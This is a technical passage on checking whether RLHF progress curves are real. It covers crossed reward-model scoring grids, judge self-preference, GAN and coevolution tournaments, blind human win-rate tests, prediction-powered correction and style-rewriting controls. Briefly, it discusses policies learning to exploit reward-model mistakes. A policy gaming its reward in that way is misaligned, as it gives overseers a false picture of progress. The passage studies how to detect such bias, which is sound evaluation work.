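Disagreement among ensemble members is a useful warning about errors they do not share. If five aligned reward models give similar estimates of the gain from π_2 to π_3 but widely different estimates of the gain from π_1 to π_2, the early part of the curve probably depends on extrapolation, and a team with a small budget for human labels should spend it there. The comparison should use each model's estimate of the gain rather than its raw scores, since raw scores can differ simply because the models have different zero points.

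Agreement is much weaker evidence. Afrin and Shihab split each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. If the parts are independent, then for J judges

variance of the average's error = shared variance + own variance / J

expected disagreement = own variance × (J − 1) / J

where disagreement is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. The shared part does not appear in the second formula. Two invented panels of five judges show the result, with every figure given as a standard deviation:

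| | Shared error | Own error | Disagreement | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Panel B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

Panel A agrees six times as closely as Panel B, and its average is twice as inaccurate.

Afrin and Shihab prove that a panel's scores alone, like a single judge's, cannot separate true quality from a shared error, such as a bonus for recent responses. Adding more judges of the same kind would therefore not reveal the bias, and the team needs evidence from outside the panel.

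When researchers measure a panel's errors against a stronger judge, random noise in that judge's scores looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. Two outside judges can correct for this, but only if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. Afrin and Shihab compared two such judges from different model families and found a rank correlation between them of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The choice of outside judge could therefore change the conclusion about the panel for open-ended chat.

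## Crossed scoring and human comparisons as tests for the bias

Averaging reward models from several rounds hides where they disagree, and those disagreements can help a team find a bias. To see them, the team has every stored reward model score every stored checkpoint's responses to the same prompts. It puts the scores on one scale, as for an ensemble, and arranges the average scores in a grid with a row for each reward model and a column for each checkpoint. With ten rounds and 1,000 prompts, the checkpoints generate 10,000 responses and the reward models assign 100,000 scores.

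If π_3 scores above π_1 in every row, that is some evidence of progress. If its lead is much larger in R_3's row than in R_1's, we can measure the disagreement:

crossed difference = [R_3(π_3) − R_3(π_1)] − [R_1(π_3) − R_1(π_1)]

Each term is an average score. Both brackets contain the true gain from π_1 to π_3, so it cancels, leaving R_3's error in measuring that gain minus R_1's error. In the earlier three-by-three table, the gain is 1.4 under R_3 and 0.6 under R_1, so the crossed difference is 0.8.

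We can't tell from this number which reward model is wrong. If the true gain is 0.8, R_3 overstates it by 0.6 and R_1 understates it by 0.2. If the true gain is 1.4, R_3 is right and R_1 understates it by 0.8.

Where the unusually high scores appear can suggest their cause. If they appear where R_k scores π_k, the policy has probably learned to exploit mistakes in the reward model it trained against. If they appear where R_(k+1) scores π_k, familiarity is a more likely explanation, because R_(k+1) is the first reward model trained on π_k's responses. These patterns are clearest when every round restarts from π_0. When training continues from the latest policy, π_3 may keep behaviors that R_1 and R_2 rewarded, so R_1 and R_2 may overrate it too.

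If annotators' taste changed between rounds, as in the earlier example of padding, R_1 and R_3 could both be correct when each scores its own round's policy higher.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues made a grid of this kind for nine language models, each of which judged its own answers and those of the others. Most of the average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. Claude v2 appeared to favour its own answers in the grid, but the researchers found almost no self-preference after adjusting for human ratings.

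Like an ensemble, the grid cannot reveal an error that all the reward models share. Suppose they all overrate confident answers, adding 0.3 points to π_3's score and nothing to π_1's. Every row then shows 0.3 points of false progress, and the crossed difference stays the same.

### Earlier tournaments between snapshots

Researchers have used similar grids for other systems that train in turns. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces fake images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) saved 20 snapshots of each from one training run on photographs of house numbers. Every discriminator judged images from every generator, and a generator's win rate was the share of its images that the discriminators misjudged as real. The generators' average win rates rose during training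 much as an outside measure of image quality did.

The team also tried leaving out contests between snapshots from distant points in training. Average win rates were then uninformative, because different generators faced discriminators of different strength, but a rating system similar to Elo still tracked the improvement. Such ratings could help an RLHF team that can afford human comparisons of neighbouring checkpoints but not of every pair.

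GAN tournaments have an advantage over a grid of reward models because the researchers knew whether each image was real or generated. They also tested each discriminator on real images, so they could penalise one that labelled everything fake. Nobody has comparable correct answers for the helpfulness of a chat response. Even so, Olsson and colleagues describe their scores as relative to the snapshots in the tournament, and they offer no theory of when a discriminator can classify images unlike those it trained on. Their contests also evaluated images one at a time, so a generator that kept producing similar images could still do well.

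An even older version of the test comes from research on coevolution, in which two populations of programs evolve by competing with each other. In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed playing the best individual of each generation against the best opponents from all earlier generations. If evolution has made steady progress, recent individuals should beat old opponents, and by larger margins the older those opponents are. The equivalent in RLHF would be to score new checkpoints with old reward models.

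The resulting plots are often hard to interpret. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, found 22 of them in the literature. Eight showed smooth progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular tartan pattern. They simulated players of rock–paper–scissors and showed that the tartan pattern could come from irregular cycling, where populations keep abandoning and rediscovering the same strategies, or from random drift. An RLHF project could cycle in a similar way if annotators' preferences shifted from long answers to short ones and back. With only three or four rounds, the grid would have too few cells to distinguish a cycle from chance.

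Even a clear pattern of progress may apply only to the run that produced it. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved virtual creatures that fought for control of a cube. Some champions beat every opponent from their own run but did much worse against champions from other runs. Miconi and Channon compare testing creatures only against their own population to "a confusion between the training set and the test set". The grid for a progress curve should therefore include at least one scorer from outside the project.

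### Grids with a known answer

When the true scores are available, we can check what a grid's pattern means. Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which every purchase earns a known reward between 0 and 1. They compared a judge that followed a fixed rubric with an evolved judge, whose code an automated search had rewritten to predict rewards on clothing purchases. They then froze both judges and used each to guide the rewriting of a shopping program for other kinds of product.

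Both judges scored the same 500 attempts from each of two programs, one adapted under each judge. From the paper's figures for the judges' average errors, we can calculate this grid:

| | Program adapted under the fixed judge | Program adapted under the evolved judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.703 | 0.737 | +0.035 |
| Fixed judge's score | 0.531 | 0.508 | −0.023 |
| Evolved judge's score | 0.672 | 0.688 | +0.016 |

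Each judge ranked the program it had guided above the other, but only the fixed judge favoured its own program relative to the true rewards. The evolved judge understated its program's lead by 0.019. The fixed judge understated the same lead by 0.057, which was enough to reverse the ranking. The crossed difference of 0.038 is the gap between these two errors. Without the true rewards, we might have concluded from the grid that both judges favoured their own programs. The differences are small and there were only two programs, so another set of tasks might give a different pattern.

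On partly completed purchases, the evolved judge had a lower average error than the fixed judge, by 23.4% on the program it had guided and 24.7% on the other. But it overrated complete failures more, by 0.40 on the guided program's 15 failures and 0.30 on the other program's 22, while the fixed judge overrated both sets by about 0.15. Errors like the evolved judge's could hide real progress. If 30% of π_1's attempts failed completely and only 5% of π_3's did, overrating each failure by 0.35 would make the improvement look about 0.09 smaller than it was.

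Teng and colleagues also tried to correct the fixed judge by fitting a curve from its scores to the known rewards on clothing tasks. On attempts from the programs this judge had guided, the correction reduced its average error only from 0.2252 to 0.2227, compared with 0.1682 for the evolved judge. So the fixed judge's main problem was what it rewarded, not the scale of its scores.

*JET* compares programs at one point in time, but a progress curve also depends on how a scorer's error changes during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the main reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout training. A second judge, built on the same 27-billion-parameter model but read out differently, stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below it. The gap therefore varied by 0.02 for the main reward and 0.04 for the second judge. Both changes are small, but the policy's accuracy on a separate test rose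 by only about 0.05 over the whole run.

The error also depended on the prompts. When the researchers trained a policy only on problems that the original model usually failed, the average reward was 0.28 and the true accuracy was 0.17. The same kind of reward overrated answers to these hard problems but underrated answers to a mixed set. A team should keep the prompts fixed and plot easy and hard prompts separately, since a single average could hide opposite errors.

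The study included a control policy that received random rewards, and its accuracy hardly changed. An RLHF team could add such a policy to its grid. If a reward model scored the policy well above its starting point, the team would have reason to suspect that the reward model raises scores for changes that don't improve the answers.

### A blind test with people

Open-ended chat has no answer key, so the most direct test for recency bias is to ask people. In the running example, R_3 scores π_3 0.9 points above π_2 and therefore predicts that people will prefer π_3's response 71% of the time. To test this prediction, a team can:

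1. Collect fresh prompts that played no part in training or in choosing the checkpoints.
2. Have π_2 and π_3 answer each prompt once, with the same sampling settings.
3. Show people the two responses in random order, without saying which checkpoint wrote which.
4. Count how often they choose π_3's response, with ties counting as half.
5. Use the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate R_3's predicted probability for each pair, and average these probabilities.

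The last step averages the probabilities because, as noted earlier, counting how often R_3 scores π_3 higher can exaggerate the lead that R_3 predicts.

Suppose the true win rate is 55% and the team collects 400 pairs. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 400) = 0.049

or about 5 points. A typical result would be 55%, with an interval from 50% to 60%. This is enough to reject R_3's prediction of 71%, though barely enough to show that π_3 is better than π_2 at all. For a bias this large, about 76 pairs would give the team an 80% chance of rejecting the prediction. If R_3 had predicted 60%, the team would need about 780.

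These calculations treat the pairs as independent. If five people judge 80 pairs each and one of them strongly prefers short answers, the real margin of error is wider. It is better to spread the pairs over many people and resample by person as well as by prompt when calculating the margin.

Experienced annotators may prefer the newer style out of habit, even when the checkpoints' names are hidden. A team could check for this by giving half of the pairs to people who never worked on the project. If these newcomers chose π_3 52% of the time and the experienced annotators chose it 60% of the time, the size of π_3's advantage would depend on whose preferences the team wanted to measure. With 200 pairs in each group, though, an 8-point gap could easily be due to chance.

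Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints shows where the curve is wrong, but the errors add up over several steps. Near a 50% win rate, 400 pairs give each step a standard error of about 0.1 points, so the total over five steps has a standard error of about 0.22. Comparing the first and last checkpoints directly on another 400 pairs measures the total more precisely and checks whether the steps add up. Anthropic's snapshot comparisons provided this kind of human evidence within a single run, but the test is most useful for checkpoints from different rounds.

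### Correcting many scores with a few labels

The team can use the same human choices to correct the reward model's predictions on a much larger set of prompts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining a few trusted labels with many cheap predictions. For a win rate, it works as follows:

corrected win rate = average prediction on the unlabelled prompts − average of (prediction − human choice) on the labelled prompts

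Suppose the reward model predicts that π_3 has a 71% win rate against π_2 on 5,000 unlabelled prompts. On another 400 prompts from the same source, labelled by people, it predicts 70%, but people choose π_3 only 56% of the time. The reward model is 14 points too high on the labelled prompts, so the corrected win rate is 71 − 14 = 57%.

In the human comparisons, π_3's win rate was 56%. The reward model's predictions suggest that the labelled prompts happened to be one point less favourable to π_3 than the larger set, so the corrected estimate is 57%. Almost all the information about the size of the gain comes from people, and the reward model only helps to adjust for which prompts they saw.

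The standard error of the corrected figure is

√(variance of (prediction − choice) / 400 + variance of the predictions / 5,000)

If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.4 with human choices, the 95% margin of error is 4.5 points, compared with 4.9 points for the 400 human choices alone. The 5,000 extra predictions therefore improve precision as much as about 70 more human choices would.

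*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives that when the unlabelled set is much larger than the labelled one, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between people's score differences and the metric's. A correlation of 0.4 saves about 16% of the labels, and 0.7 saves about 49%. Adding a constant to every predicted difference doesn't change the correlation, so a reward model that always gives π_3 an extra 0.7 points can save as many labels as one without the bias.

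The method was tested on six sets of machine translations in which humans had rated every output. In one test, 95% intervals calculated from an automatic metric alone contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone. Using different source texts for the two systems would have increased the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset, which is another reason to have both checkpoints answer the same prompts.

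Poor predictions can make the corrected estimate less precise than the human average alone, because subtracting an unrelated prediction adds noise. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the predictions by a weight estimated from the data. If the predictions are useless, the weight is close to zero and the estimate is essentially the human average. The number of human labels saved is also limited when the judge is weak relative to the model it evaluates. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a result that if the judge and the model are equally accurate, methods for removing the judge's bias can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed. The newest reward models may often be in this position, since they judge policies of about their own ability.

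The method makes no assumption about how accurate the reward model is, but it does require the labelled prompts to be a random sample from the same source as the unlabelled ones. If the team sends annotators only the prompts on which its reward models disagree, it has to weight the results to allow for this. The reward model also must not have trained on the labels used to correct it, because it would then look more accurate on the labelled prompts than it is on the others. Labels from a blind test are valuable training data, but if the team trains the next reward model on them, it needs new labels to correct that model.

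With very few labels, the usual formula can understate uncertainty. In simulations for the translation study, the standard test too often detected differences that did not exist when the labelled sample was small. A permutation test was more reliable. It repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random to show how large a gap chance can produce, and it assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

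Each correction applies to only one pair of checkpoints. The 14 points in the example measure R_3's error in comparing π_3 with π_2. R_3's error in comparing π_2 with π_1 could have the opposite sign.

### Rewriting old answers in the new style

Human comparisons can show that a reward model overrates π_3, but not why. One possible reason is that the reward model favors π_3's style. A team can test this by rewriting π_1's answers in that style and rescoring them, as suggested earlier.

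Xu and colleagues measured how much evidence short and elaborated versions of the same content gave about a judge's preference for elaboration. The evidence, in units of log-likelihood, was 10.8 with 8 pieces of content and 172.7 with 40. When they ignored which versions shared their content, the evidence was exactly zero at both sizes. A few hundred rewritten answers could therefore be more informative about style than any number of ordinary scores.

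Rewriting can change more than an answer's style, so as a control, the team should have the same rewriter paraphrase π_1's answers in their original style. The score difference between the two rewritten versions measures the effect of style better than the difference from the original does. People should check both versions for added, lost or corrected facts. Because the new style may be a real improvement, they should then choose between the versions without knowing which is which.

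Suppose R_3 scores the paraphrases 0.1 points above the originals and the restyled answers 0.5 points above them, so R_3 adds 0.4 points for the new style. People prefer the restyled answer to the paraphrase 52% of the time, which corresponds to 0.08 points. R_3 therefore overvalues the style by 0.32 points. In the running example, R_3 overstates the gain from π_1 to π_3 by 0.6 points, so style would explain about half of the bias. The rest might come from content, such as confident claims that R_3 cannot check.

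The reverse test, rewriting π_3's answers in π_1's style, is also useful. If R_3's scores fall by about 0.4 points, the estimate is more credible. If they hardly change, the effect of style probably depends on the content. For example, R_3 might reward headings on π_1's long answers but not on π_3's shorter ones.

Subtracting a style effect from the curve is safe only if people don't value the style. Xu and colleagues tested a rule that applied a correction for elaboration or length only if the corrected scores agreed with a few trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores did. In 6,000 trials at each label count of 10 or more, the rule never applied a correction when the feature was a real sign of quality. The trials came from only 60 sets of items, so the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 6%. The rule was also very conservative, applying only 59% of the corrections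 when the feature was irrelevant to quality, even with 40 labels.

### A protocol for reporting a progress curve

A team that publishes a progress curve could follow these steps, choosing the prompts and checkpoints before it looks at any scores:

1. Name the reward model, and say which checkpoints trained against it and how many of its training comparisons came from each round.
2. Describe the prompts, the sampling settings and how the team selected the checkpoints.
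3. Publish the whole grid of scores, with error bars, and include at least one scorer from outside the project.
4. Report blind human win rates for the latest step and for the last checkpoint against the first, next to the reward model's predictions for the same pairs. Give the number of pairs and say who judged them.
5. If there are enough labels, plot the corrected gains alongside the uncorrected ones.
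6. Report how much the newest reward model's scores change when old answers are rewritten in the new style, and whether people prefer the rewritten versions.
7. If there are no human comparisons between rounds, label the vertical axis "average score from R_3" rather than "quality".
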